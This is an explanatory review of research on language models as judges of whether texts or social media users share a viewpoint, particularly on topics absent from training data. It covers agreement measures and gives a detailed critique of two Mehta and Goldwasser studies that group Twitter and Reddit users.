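# How reliably language models judge similarity of viewpoint on topics absent from their training data

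## What a model is asked when it judges similarity

Researchers with more text than they can read now often use large language models to read it for them. One task is to decide whether two people, or two pieces of writing, express the same view. Suppose two users post about the same protest. One writes that the marchers are right and that the police must answer for what happened. The other writes that the march was a disgrace and that the organisers should pay for the damage. A researcher asks the model whether the two users share a perspective. The words alone show that they don't. The question is harder when the posts are short and indirect and the protest took place last week, so the model's training data contains nothing about it.

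A model that judges similarity is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a verdict or a score on material it is shown. Most research on LLM judges concerns quality. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026), a study of bias in such judges, divides the usual practice into pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two texts. A similarity judge may also receive two texts, but it has to say how they relate, and someone must first decide which relation counts.

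Similarity here means having the same perspective, which is the attitude a person or text takes towards a subject. The two protest posts share a subject but have opposite perspectives. *An Interactive Framework for Profiling News Media Sources* (Mehta and Goldwasser, 2023), which grouped Twitter users with some help from language models, counts users as having the same perspective if they "discuss the same entity in a similar way". This leaves open how similar the users' views must be. One of the paper's examples groups a user who accuses Black Lives Matter leaders of stealing the organisation's money with a user who calls the movement hypocritical for its silence about a man whom police shot in Seattle. That grouping is correct for dividing supporters from critics, but someone studying why people turned against the movement would want to separate the two users. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs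 through Latent Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that the definition of a perspective, and the right level of detail, depend on context.

Researchers usually score a model's similarity judgments against ratings that people gave the same material. These ratings reflect what particular readers considered similar under particular instructions. They can be wrong, and the raters can disagree with each other.

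An unfamiliar topic is an event, term or dispute that was absent from the judging model's training data or very rare in it. Topics are often unfamiliar because they are recent, but an old quarrel in a small town can be just as unfamiliar as last week's protest. Showing that a topic is unfamiliar to a model takes separate work.

### Four forms of the task

In the simplest form, the model gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether two texts share a viewpoint. This kind of task is older than LLM judges. In 2019, researchers held a public competition in "same-side" classification, in which a system reads two arguments from one debate and decides whether they support the same side. *Same Side Stance Classification Task* (2020), which describes one entry, reports that the data were arguments about abortion and gay marriage from four debating websites, paired into about 34,000 same-side and 30,000 different-side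 cases.

However, a "no" can mean either that the texts disagree or that they are too unrelated to agree or disagree. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) gives pairs of arguments a separate score for this second condition, orthogonality, and finds that it predicts whether two arguments share a side less well than scores for agreement and disagreement do. In *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares answers from people and models to questions about driving in Lima and New York, the judge first decides whether two answers concern the same thing, and only then whether they agree. The study had tried embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure the distance between them, but unrelated and contradictory answers both came out as dissimilar.

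Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, compare policy documents using a numerical score, which allows for degrees of similarity. They sort the contents of each document under fifteen headings, such as watermarking or international cooperation. For each heading, a model summarises both documents, describes the differences and assigns a score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the document pairs on the same scale, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, which is a large gap on a six-point scale. The scale also has the ambiguity that *Robusto-2* tries to remove. The procedure assigns 0 if one document has nothing under a heading, so a low score may mean that the policies conflict or that one document doesn't cover the topic.

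A model can also be asked to choose among graded labels, a format between a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical score. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models produce a narrower range of ideas than people do when writing about public controversies. Their judge compares arguments from the same debate two at a time and labels each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The measure of uniqueness depends entirely on these labels, since an argument counts as unique if no other in its group is equivalent or strongly overlapping. By that count, 65.3% of the main arguments in human essays for *The New York Times* were unique within their debate, against 3.4% of those that models wrote when given only the question.

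In the grouping form, the model receives several items at once and sorts them. Mehta and Goldwasser use a short prompt, "Which users have the same perspective?" Merging survey or test answers is a variant. *MuseScorer* (2025) scores the originality of answers to a creativity test in which people think of uses for an everyday object. The model receives a new idea with a set of comparison ideas and judges whether the new one is an obvious rephrasing of any of them. If so, the two go into the same bucket.

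Grouping requires a consistency that separate verdicts do not. If Ana belongs with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana belongs with Carla. Judged pair by pair, a moderate may resemble both neighbours while the neighbours do not resemble each other. To keep those neighbours apart, a grouping must separate the moderate from at least one of them. Grouping also gives the model more chances to match items that share a subject but not a viewpoint. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) addresses this with two calls to the model. The items come from two explanations of why a text looks human-written or AI-written. In the first call, the model groups items that make the same point, without information about which way each item leans or why. The second call adds the leanings and reasons, and the model decides whether those match as well. When two people audited 32 documents, the scores for "same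 point" were at least as high as those for "same reason" on every measure, which suggests that it is easier to identify a shared point than a shared reason.

In the odd-one-out task, a rater, human or model, sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. The rater doesn't have to decide what a "3" on a rating scale means or how similar is similar enough, only which two items are closest to each other. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time, compared with half the time for an even mix of yes-or-no pairs. The disadvantage is that the rater must pick one even when all three people agree or all hold unrelated views, and may then choose based on tone or length.

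### What can be read off the text

A model may be able to judge some pairs without knowing the topic. Körner, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021) wrote test pairs that illustrate this in *On Classifying whether Two Texts are on the Same Side*. One pair consists of "The gay marriage ban goes against human rights" and "Banning gay marriage is not a violation of the human rights." A reader who had never heard of the controversy could tell that these are opposed, since one denies the other. Another pair combines the first claim with a sentence saying that denying gay people adoption violates their human rights. In the test, this pair counts as the same side, but a person could consistently hold one view and reject the other. A reader groups them by knowing which views each camp in the debate tends to hold.

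Much political writing is of the second sort. "All lives matter" does not literally contradict "Black lives matter", but in the United States it became a retort to the movement. A model trained only on text from before then would have little reason to treat the two as opposed. Or suppose the protest posts had read "Well done, Councillor Reyes" and "The bridge crowd got what it asked for." Whether these two users agree depends on what the councillor said and who was on the bridge, and a model cannot work out either from knowledge of English alone.

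The organisers of the same-side competition had conjectured that systems could solve the task without knowledge of the topic. Körner and colleagues tested this on small language models of the period, which they trained on labelled pairs. Their best model reached 86.6% accuracy when the individual arguments in the test also appeared, in other pairings, in the training set. Accuracy fell to about 62% with new arguments, where always choosing the more common label would have given 53%. On the 175 hand-written pairs the model scored 43.4%, and it labelled 77 of the 100 opposed pairs "same side". Körner and colleagues concluded that the harder cases need topic-specific knowledge and a deeper representation of what each argument means.

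The failure on negation was found in models from 2021 and is a poor guide to current ones. A less expected and more important result is that accuracy on new arguments was about the same whether the model had trained on the same topic or on the other one (61.7% within topics, 62.4% and 61.2% across them). The high scores came from arguments the model had already seen, so a model that judges familiar debates well may be relying partly on recall. This is only indirect evidence about topics absent from training data, because the models had probably read about both topics in their general training, before they saw any labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues' data don't provide direct evidence either. They excluded debates that depend on fast-changing events because a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, would distort the essays it wrote.

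Missing knowledge is a practical problem because it may not show in the judge's answer. A prompt that allows only "same" or "different" will get one of the two, whether or not the model has information about Councillor Reyes. The human raters, meanwhile, may know about Reyes from the news.

### Measuring agreement with people

Take 100 pairs of posts that a person and a judge have each labelled.

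| | Judge: same | Judge: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: same | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Human: different | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two labels match, which here is 74 plus 4, or 78%. This is lower than the 80% a judge would have scored by answering "same" every time without reading anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that two raters would reach by luck if each kept their own label frequencies and handed the labels out at random. Here both would say "same" in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of cases and "different" in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so Pₑ is 74%. Then

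κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.15.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa is about 0.15, which is "slight" agreement on the conventional scale that *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applies to LLM judges. On that scale, "slight" goes up to 0.20 and "substantial" begins at 0.61.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It calculates Dₑ from all the raters' labels pooled together. In the example, the pool holds 170 "same" and 30 "different" labels, so two labels drawn from it would differ about 25.6% of the time. The raters differed 22% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.14. With two raters and two labels, the measures differ little. Alpha is more useful when there are many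 raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the labels have an order, since it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these coefficients, argue that weighted measures of this kind suit many text-labelling tasks better than kappa, although their values are even harder to interpret.

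Often most items get the same label, and raw agreement can then mean almost nothing. Artstein gives the example of a text of 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for three models that labelled the same answers. In one category nearly every label was "false", so percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because the models did not pick out the same few exceptions.

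Correlation, usually Pearson's r, suits numerical scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It ignores a constant offset. If a person scores four document pairs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, r is 1 even though they disagree on every pair. The offset doesn't affect the order of the pairs, but it matters if every pair scoring 4 or more will be treated as equivalent. Han and colleagues tested judges on the accuracy of answers, not similarity of viewpoint. They found that 36 of 54 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and that only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

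*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and alpha together because each can mislead alone. For example, two of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study labelled 100 pairs of arguments and reached a kappa of 0.61 with four labels, and 0.80 after merging these into "substantially overlapping" or not. Their model judge matched each of them on 93% of the merged labels, but this is a raw percentage and cannot be compared with the 0.80 without knowing how many pairs received each merged label.

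*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa or alpha to choose a judge at all, because they measure consistency between raters rather than accuracy against a correct answer, and because they fall when one label is rare. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of "same" pairs and 90% of "different" pairs has a kappa of 0.80 if the two are equally common, but about 0.43 if 95 pairs in 100 are "same". The paper proposes averaging the accuracy on each label instead, which gives 90% in both cases. For the judge in the table, which found 74 of the 80 "same" pairs but only 4 of the 20 "different" ones, the average is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is better when the right answer is certain, as it can be for texts that researchers wrote to agree or disagree, but with ordinary posts about a protest, the reference is only another reader's opinion.

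## The first study of grouping users by viewpoint

Mehta and Goldwasser, two computer scientists at Purdue University, grouped Twitter users by viewpoint as a step towards predicting how reliable a news outlet is and which way it leans. They were not studying LLM judges, but when they explained why a person had to check the groups, they wrote that language models "can't reason well about user similarity on unseen topics". The study gives some direct evidence for this, but less than the sentence suggests, and the evidence is old. They posted the paper in September 2023 and used the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered in February of that year.

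The study focused on groups of users because misinformation and slanted news tend to circulate in close-knit communities. If a group of like-minded users mostly shares left-leaning outlets, then an unknown outlet popular with the group probably leans left as well. The correct labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Each outlet had one label for factuality (high, mixed or low) and one for bias (left, center or right).

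### How the study formed its groups

Mehta and Goldwasser started with a graph that links outlets to the articles they publish, and Twitter users to the articles they tweet and the accounts they follow. They trained a neural network on this graph to predict the outlets' labels. The network also computes an embedding for each user, and users with similar connections get similar embeddings. The training data covered general news and posts from early 2019. The test data covered later posts about Black Lives Matter, from a second graph with no links to the first.

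The researchers then clustered the test users by their embeddings and kept the two clusters whose members had the most uniform predicted labels. Within each cluster, they kept only users who had tweeted an article about the person or organisation that came up most often there. They did this so that everyone in a cluster would be discussing the same subject.

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, summarised each remaining user in a sentence, based on the user's profile and some tweets. One user wrote that they came from a police family and that George Floyd would probably be alive if the police had not used excessive force. GPT-3 wrote that this user blames the police for Floyd's death and thinks that police unions protected the officer responsible.

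The researchers gave ChatGPT the summaries and asked only which users had the same perspective. A person then read the summaries and ChatGPT's answer and decided which users belonged together. In the first round, this person kept three users and rejected nine. Over four rounds, the totals were 16 kept and 18 rejected. Each round, which Mehta and Goldwasser call an interaction, produced two groups.

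Groups this small would barely affect the graph, so the researchers used GPT-3 to add more users to them. They clustered the remaining users again and picked those whose embeddings were closest to each group. GPT-3 read summaries of these candidates, along with an example showing whom the person had accepted and rejected, and decided which candidates to admit. The researchers could repeat this expansion or start a new pair of groups from the users left out. Finally, without using new labels, they linked the members of each group in the graph and trained the network to give them similar embeddings. The network then predicted the outlets' factuality and bias again.

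To find out what the person contributed, Mehta and Goldwasser also ran the procedure without human input. They accepted ChatGPT's groups unchanged and expanded them in the same way.

### The Black Lives Matter results

The main measure is macro F1. For a single label, such as "left", F1 combines the share of outlets labeled left that really are left with the share of left outlets that the network found. Macro F1 is the average over the three labels, so a network can't score well if it neglects a rare label, whereas its accuracy would fall only a little. One run that used neither ChatGPT nor a person reached 48.71% accuracy on political bias but a macro F1 of only 21.83. A program that gave every outlet the same label would get almost exactly those scores if that label were right 48.7% of the time.

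| Source of the groups | Groups | Expansion rounds | Factuality, macro F1 | Political bias, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 28.48 | 27.43 |
| ChatGPT alone | 2 | 2 | 28.05 | 27.84 |
| ChatGPT and a person | 2 | 2 | 38.03 | 33.40 |
| ChatGPT alone | 4 | 2 | 28.62 | 33.22 |
| ChatGPT and a person | 4 | 2 | 32.36 | 32.00 |
| ChatGPT alone | 6 | 2 | 26.88 | 29.22 |
| ChatGPT and a person | 6 | 2 | 32.36 | 33.91 |
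| ChatGPT and a person | 2 | 4 | 35.03 | 45.13 |

Using ChatGPT's groups gave almost the same factuality score as the baseline, while using the corrected groups gave a better score in every run. The best score, 38.03, required a single interaction.

The results for political bias are less clear. The best macro F1 was 45.13 with a person and 33.22 with ChatGPT alone, but the run with a person had four rounds of expansion, and no run with ChatGPT alone had more than two. When the number of groups and rounds is the same, runs with a person scored 5.6 points higher with two groups and 4.7 higher with six, but 1.2 lower with four. Mehta and Goldwasser write that all the runs with a person outperformed all those without, which is not true of macro F1 for bias.

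Small differences in this table may be noise. The two test sets contain 156 and 179 outlets, so one percentage point of accuracy represents fewer than two outlets, and the paper gives no error bars. More human help did not reliably raise the scores. The factuality score was highest after one interaction and lower after two or three. The ten-point gain in factuality with two groups is harder to attribute to chance.

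The researchers repeated the experiment on posts about abortion and feminism. Human correction raised the score for bias from 33.21 to as much as 40.33. The score for factuality rose from 23.32 to 25.24 in one run and fell to 19.64 in another. The researchers did not run ChatGPT alone on this topic, so these figures cannot show how good its groups were.

Mehta and Goldwasser also calculated how many users in each Black Lives Matter group had the group's most common bias label, because they expected people who share a perspective to usually share a political leaning.

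| Most common label in the corrected group | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 50% | about 60% |
| Right | about 37% | about 58% |
| Right | about 43% | 100% |
| Center | 40% | 50% |
| Left | about 71% | about 66% |

The corrected groups were more politically uniform in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the only left-leaning group, ChatGPT did slightly better alone. This is the closest the study comes to scoring the groups directly, but political leaning only roughly indicates perspective, since two conservatives can disagree about whether the police killed George Floyd unlawfully. The study also gives the percentages without group sizes, and 100% is much weaker evidence of uniformity in a group of four than in a group of forty.

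### Three answers that the study counts as failures

The paper prints three of ChatGPT's answers as examples of bad grouping. Only one of them is clearly wrong.

In the first example, all three users criticise Black Lives Matter. One calls the movement hypocritical, and another objects to the organisation and its goals. According to GPT-3's summary, the third thinks that the movement glorifies a convicted cop killer, makes unrealistic demands and causes problems for innocent people. ChatGPT replied that the first two had a similar perspective and that the third appeared to share it. Mehta and Goldwasser consider this vague and mistaken, because the third user is "clearly more hostile". However, they define a shared perspective using the example of users who are all against the Black Lives Matter protests, and by that definition ChatGPT's answer is correct. It would be wrong if the groups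 were supposed to separate mild critics from fierce ones, but the prompt didn't ask for that.

The second example is a real failure. The first user believes that Floyd's autopsy showed a bad heart, drug use and COVID-19, but no life-threatening injuries. The second says that the movement is being used to further a communist agenda. The third criticises the organisation and its leaders, and also mentions gun violence in Chicago and a boycott of a brewery that supported the movement. ChatGPT grouped no one, and its explanation was that it had too little information and the users were discussing different topics. Mehta and Goldwasser rightly point out that at least the second and third users belong together. ChatGPT's caution is easier to defend for the first user, because the summary never mentions the movement and a reader has to know that people cited the autopsy to argue that the police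 were not to blame.

The third example concerns Kamala Harris. Two users support her, and the third posts about the inauguration of Joe Biden and Harris, including how to watch it and what highlights to expect. ChatGPT described all three as supportive. Mehta and Goldwasser say the third user is probably just reporting news, and suggest that the word "highlights" misled ChatGPT. ChatGPT's description is probably wrong, since nothing in the summary of the third user expresses support. But the paper prints only the summary, and the user's tweets might have shown whether the user supported Harris.

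ChatGPT did not need recent news to avoid the two real or probable errors. The second example required recognizing that two descriptions of one movement were both hostile, and the third required recognizing that telling people how to watch an event is not an endorsement. The weaker models of early 2023 could presumably have made such mistakes about a much older dispute too. The paper does not count these mistakes, so it is unclear how common they were.

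### Was unfamiliarity the cause?

The scores in the first table are for labelling news outlets. ChatGPT's judgments affect them only indirectly, through clustering, expansion and retraining. Mehta and Goldwasser never counted how often ChatGPT and the person agreed that two users shared a perspective, though both had read the same summaries. Without that count, nobody can calculate a kappa or even a raw percentage of agreement between the two.

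A better outlet score is weak evidence that a group of users shares a view, because the score can rise for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. In a companion study, *Interactively Learning Social Media Representations Improves News Source Factuality Detection* (Mehta and Goldwasser, 2023), people linked similar users directly in the graph, without a language model. The study also simulated those people with a rule that linked two users if the outlets they were connected to had the same factuality label, regardless of the users' opinions. On one set of Black Lives Matter outlets, the rule raised macro F1 for factuality from 27.65 to 32.22, while the human links raised it to 30.03. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the test labels and added 2,162 links, compared with 84 by the person, but the human links still gave higher accuracy.

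A further complication is that many of the summaries state the user's attitude outright, with phrases such as "critical of the Black Lives Matter movement". GPT-3 had to infer the user's position in a current dispute from a few tweets, which is the part of the task that depends most on knowing the topic. ChatGPT then only had to compare descriptions of attitudes. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, it should have caused errors in the summaries first, but the summaries were not checked against the tweets. Any errors in them would have affected both the person's and ChatGPT's judgments.

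GPT-3's part in the expansion also counts against the idea that ChatGPT grouped users poorly because the topic was unfamiliar. In the most successful runs, GPT-3 decided which new users to admit on the same topic, but it was also given a worked example of a person's choices. The example contained very little news about the topic, but it showed how alike two users must be to count as having the same perspective. ChatGPT's prompt didn't specify this, which may be why its groups were poor.

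The most serious gap is that Mehta and Goldwasser did not test ChatGPT on a familiar topic for comparison. It might have done just as badly at grouping people who were arguing about a topic certainly covered by its training data, such as the Vietnam War. "Unseen" in this study means unseen by the graph network, which had not been trained on the later posts. The study has a comparison only for the network, whose macro F1 for factuality was 53.19 on a general collection of outlets and 28.48 on the Black Lives Matter outlets. The test posts date from June 2019 to May 2022, and Mehta and Goldwasser did not check which of the events in them ChatGPT's training data covered.

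Mehta and Goldwasser do not make clear whether they think the weakness is specific to new topics. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that ChatGPT cannot capture user similarity accurately, "particularly for new news events". On a 2024 poster about the work, *An Interactive Framework for Profiling News Sources*, they state that language models can detect similar text but "can't model user preferences well", whatever the topic. The experiment is compatible with both claims. It shows that a person's corrections made the groups more useful for profiling news outlets, most clearly for factuality, but not that ChatGPT would have needed less correction on a familiar topic.

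### How clear-cut were the human judgments?

One computer science PhD student made all the human decisions in the main study, and saw ChatGPT's answer before making each one. Those answers may have influenced the student, and with only one rater, the study could not measure how much people would have disagreed.

Mehta and Goldwasser defend this choice by arguing that the task was easy. They call the distinctions "very clear-cut" because users who were only borderline similar were not supposed to be grouped. They therefore think that people with different backgrounds or beliefs would have made much the same decisions. They add that the graph network could learn to ignore an occasional bad group, and that a larger project could hire several experts and take a majority vote.

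The defence is partly convincing, because it does not take a panel of experts to tell a user who calls climate change a hoax from one who wants more done about it. But someone still has to decide which users are borderline. Leaving them out also makes the comparison with ChatGPT less fair, because ChatGPT's prompt did not mention the rule. In the first printed example, a reader who applied the rule strictly might exclude the most hostile user, while ChatGPT was asked only who had the same perspective and included that user.

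The companion study used more than one rater, so it gives some idea of how much people differ. The raters looked at small graphs of users, articles and outlets, with profiles, tweets and headlines attached, and linked whatever seemed similar or likely to interact. They were told not to make a link if the case was subjective or they had too little information. Each graph took about three minutes. In one session, three PhD students worked through ten graphs each and made 65 different links. Mehta and Goldwasser report that 31 links were repeated across raters, which they call a reasonable level of agreement. If the 31 are among the 65, more than half of the links came from only one person, even though all the raters had been told to skip doubtful cases. The paper gives no chance-corrected figure, and readers can't calculate one without knowing how many possible links all three raters left unmade.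 The links are also of several kinds, including links between users and articles, so the numbers don't measure agreement about users' perspectives alone.

Some of the links are odd. In the climate change data, a rater linked a user who shared optimistic climate news with a user whose profile described a Christian and "#Goodnews seeker". The researchers explain the link by saying that the second user likes good news and the first supplies it. That may be a sensible guess about whose posts the second user would enjoy, but the profile, as printed, contains no opinion about the climate. A judge that did not link them would have followed the definition of a shared perspective more closely than the rater did.

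More recent evidence from a different task suggests that not all ordinary opinions are clear-cut. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, four graduate students labelled 40 randomly chosen statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four agreed on only 15, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.558. A language model's labels were about as close to the consensus as a single student's. The sample included doubtful statements of the kind that Mehta and Goldwasser's rater could set aside, so their rater may well have been consistent on the remaining users. Setting doubtful users aside is harder for anyone who has to sort every user in a dataset.

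### No rerun with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the grouping experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The same researchers came closest in *Using RL to Identify Divisive Perspectives Improves LLMs Abilities to Identify Communities* (Mehta and Goldwasser, 2024), which reused the Black Lives Matter data. In that study, ChatGPT formed the groups without human correction, but with added guidance in the prompt.

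Some later papers that cite the study also profile news outlets, but they do not group users. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) uses a graph built from GPT-3.5's lists of five websites similar to each outlet. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked the same model directly about each outlet's positions on subjects such as immigration and gun control. They found that performance was better for popular outlets and for those based in the United States. This compares more and less familiar material, which the grouping study does not do, but it tests what a model remembers about an outlet rather than whether it can tell that two people agree.

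## Separating shared opinion from shared subject

Anyone using an LLM judge to compare viewpoints first has to decide in what respect two items should count as similar. Suppose three people post about the same protest. Dana thinks the marchers were brave and the police were brutal. Emil agrees with her about the police but thinks the marchers were fools. Farah agrees with Dana about the marchers but thinks the police behaved well. All three posts share a subject, but Emil and Farah disagree about both the marchers and the police. If the prompt only asks who has the same perspective, a judge could reasonably pair Dana with Emil, with Farah, or with nobody.

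Putting all three in one group would be harder to defend, and this is the error researchers suspect most. The judge matches people because they discuss the same thing, even though they disagree about it. In their 2024 follow-up to the grouping study, Mehta and Goldwasser noted that language models favour "similarity of interest topics rather than nuanced opinions about them". For example, a model may call two users similar only because both discuss Donald Trump, even if their attitudes towards him differ. Mehta and Goldwasser did not count how often this happened.

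Language models are likely to mistake a shared subject for a shared opinion because people on opposite sides of a dispute use many of the same words. *Perspective Dial* (Kim, Mau and Vesey, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of football fans' posts, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Posts by Real Madrid supporters had a similarity of 0.61 both to other pro-Madrid posts and to posts supporting Barcelona, Madrid's main rival. Training the embedding model on labelled pairs changed these figures to 0.79 and 0.32. The same training worked less well for opinion pieces about the 2024 US election. New left-leaning pieces ended up closer to the right-leaning training texts (0.62) than to the left-leaning ones (0.53).

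Kim, Mau and Vesey also point out the opposite problem. A fan who praises Madrid and a fan who insults Barcelona have the same perspective, but a judge that relied on tone would treat their views as different because one text is positive and the other negative.

Embeddings are only indirect evidence about LLM judges. An embedding model processes each text separately, whereas an LLM judge reads the texts together, along with an instruction that can specify which disagreement matters.

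### Six users from two Reddit communities

In the 2024 study, Mehta and Goldwasser added a sentence of this kind to ChatGPT's prompt and called it a focus area. They considered "Focus on Donald Trump" a poor one, because it names only a subject. They preferred "Focus on Donald Trump's views on gun control", which names an issue that might divide the users.

Unlike the 2023 study, this one scored the groups directly. The correct answers came from discussion communities on Reddit. The researchers used one for Democrats and one for conservatives in the political test, and one devoted to capitalism and one to socialism in the economic test. They paired posts from the two communities that appeared within three weeks of each other and whose titles shared at least one named entity, such as a person or organisation. For each post, they then picked three users whose comments on it had more upvotes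 than downvotes. They reasoned that members tend to downvote comments that go against the community's views, so a positive score suggests that the user belongs there.

ChatGPT first summarised what each of the six users was discussing and what their perspective was. It then received the six summaries and had to either name one group of users with similar perspectives, leaving out the rest, or leave everyone out.

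This is a better test of the suspected error than the 2023 study, because all six users discuss a common subject. The control is loose, though, because the three users from one community were commenting on one post and the three from the other community were commenting on another. A judge that matched people by the details of what they discussed could sometimes find the right group without understanding anyone's opinion. Community membership is also only a rough label for perspective, like the political leanings in the 2023 study.

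Mehta and Goldwasser did not write the focus areas by hand. They trained a small language model, T5-Base, to write one for each set of six users. To produce training examples, they gave ChatGPT the summaries with the three members of one community listed first, and asked which topics set those three apart. T5-Base learned to imitate the answers, but many of the answers were too general. The researchers therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the ones that earn a higher numerical reward more likely. They used four rewards:

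- **Coverage:** how well ChatGPT grouped the users when the focus area was in its prompt.
- **Entities:** whether the focus area mentioned people or organisations that one community discussed more than the other, with full reward for three.
- **Informativeness:** how closely the focus area resembled longer, more detailed versions that ChatGPT had written of the training examples.
- **Length:** half the reward for fewer than ten words, rising to the full reward for more than 35.

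The rewards were added one at a time, whenever performance stopped improving. Another reward, for staying close to ChatGPT's original wording, was meant to keep the sentences grammatical but had limited success. One focus area reads, "Focus on death threats on Twitter. Free-Market Republicans. the entity Twitter and its". Three PhD students rated 50 focus areas from the trained model and 50 from ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored much lower for grammar (3.00 against 4.95) but slightly higher for usefulness in finding communities (3.26 against 3.07).

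All the training data came from the two political communities between 2013 and 2016, while the Reddit test posts dated from 2018 to 2023. As in the 2023 study, the test topics were "unseen" only for the model that the researchers trained. The training data for ChatGPT, in the version available in November 2023, may have covered many of them. The study therefore tests whether advice about what to compare carries over to later topics, not whether ChatGPT can judge opinions on topics absent from its training data.

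| Focus area in ChatGPT's prompt | Politics (550 sets of users) | Economics (232 sets) | Bot detection (155 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.01 | 42.25 | 21.63 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 44.66 | 44.60 | 19.19 |
| Written by the small model after imitation | 45.48 | 44.00 | 22.55 |
| Written by the small model after reinforcement learning | 47.85 | 45.58 | 22.72 |

Focus areas from the fully trained model raised Coverage, which has a maximum of 100, by 5.84 points on politics and 3.33 on economics. On bot detection, where the two communities were automated Twitter accounts and real people, the gain was 1.09 points. Mehta and Goldwasser report this last gain as "more than 5%", which is relative to the starting score, but they give the politics and economics gains in points. Bot detection also has little to do with viewpoint, since a bot and a person can post the same opinion.

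By the paper's definition, ChatGPT wrote the focus areas after being given the correct grouping of users. If this was also true for the test sets, even a hint based on the correct answer raised Coverage by less than three points on Reddit and lowered it on bot detection.

### What guessing would score

Coverage compares ChatGPT's group with whichever real community has more members in it:

Coverage = correct / (correct + wrong + missing)

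Correct users are the members of that community whom ChatGPT names, missing users are the members it leaves out, and wrong users are the members of the other community whom it names. If ChatGPT names two Democrats and one conservative but leaves out a third Democrat, it has two correct users, one wrong and one missing, so it scores 2/4, or 50.

Mehta and Goldwasser do not report the average score for random guessing, but we can calculate it from the formula. There are 20 ways to choose three users from two communities of three. Two of these choices are complete communities and score 100. The other 18 contain two users from one community and one from the other, and score 50. The average is (2 × 100 + 18 × 50) / 20 = 55. The same calculation for other group sizes gives the following.

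| Users named at random | Possible scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.0 or 66.7 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 or 100 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 or 75.0 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Without a focus area, ChatGPT scored about the same on Reddit as a program that names two users at random. Its best result, 47.85, is lower than the score for putting all six users in one group every time, an approach that mistakes a shared subject for a shared opinion.

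This doesn't prove that ChatGPT was guessing, because it was allowed to name nobody. An appendix to the paper gives the format for an empty answer but no rule for scoring it. Under the paper's formula, an empty answer would probably score zero, since it has no correct users and three missing ones. In that case, if 24% of ChatGPT's answers on politics were empty, the rest must have averaged about 55, or higher if more were empty. The software and data files published with the paper may show whether ChatGPT was guessing.

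The bot detection scores suggest that some answers did receive zero. If each set had three users on each side, any answer that named someone would score at least 25. ChatGPT averaged 21.63 without a focus area, so at least 13% of its answers must have scored zero. The paper doesn't rule out, however, that the researchers split these sets unevenly. If five of the six accounts were bots, for example, naming a single bot would score 20.

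Coverage may therefore have risen because ChatGPT got better at telling opinions apart, returned fewer empty answers, or named more users. Naming three random users instead of two adds 13 points, more than twice the gain on politics. If ChatGPT's non-empty answers averaged 55 both with and without focus areas, a drop in empty answers from 24% to 13% would account for the whole gain. A prompt that names a specific issue might well make a model more likely to form a group. The paper reports neither the number of empty answers nor the usual size of the groups.

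The results for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, strengthen this concern. On the same 550 political sets, it scored 58.07 without focus areas and 59.21 with the best ones. Mehta and Goldwasser attribute the small gain to Llama 2 not being strong enough to make full use of the focus areas. They do not explain why this supposedly weaker model scored 16 points higher than ChatGPT without them. One possibility is that Llama 2 named more users, since naming any five of the six always scores 60.

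However, the focus area made the group smaller in all three examples in the paper. The clearest example has four users who mention Trump. One complains that he suffers no consequences for his lies, and another criticises his lies and calls his voting base fascist. A third is excited about the year 2018, and the fourth blames Democrats for Trump's rise. ChatGPT first grouped all four together. With a focus area about Trump's lies and his election, it kept only the two critics, which is the correction the method was meant to produce. In another example, the focus area was so specific that only one user remained in the group. If focus areas usually shrank the groups, naming more users would not explain the gain, but three chosen examples can't establish what usually happened.

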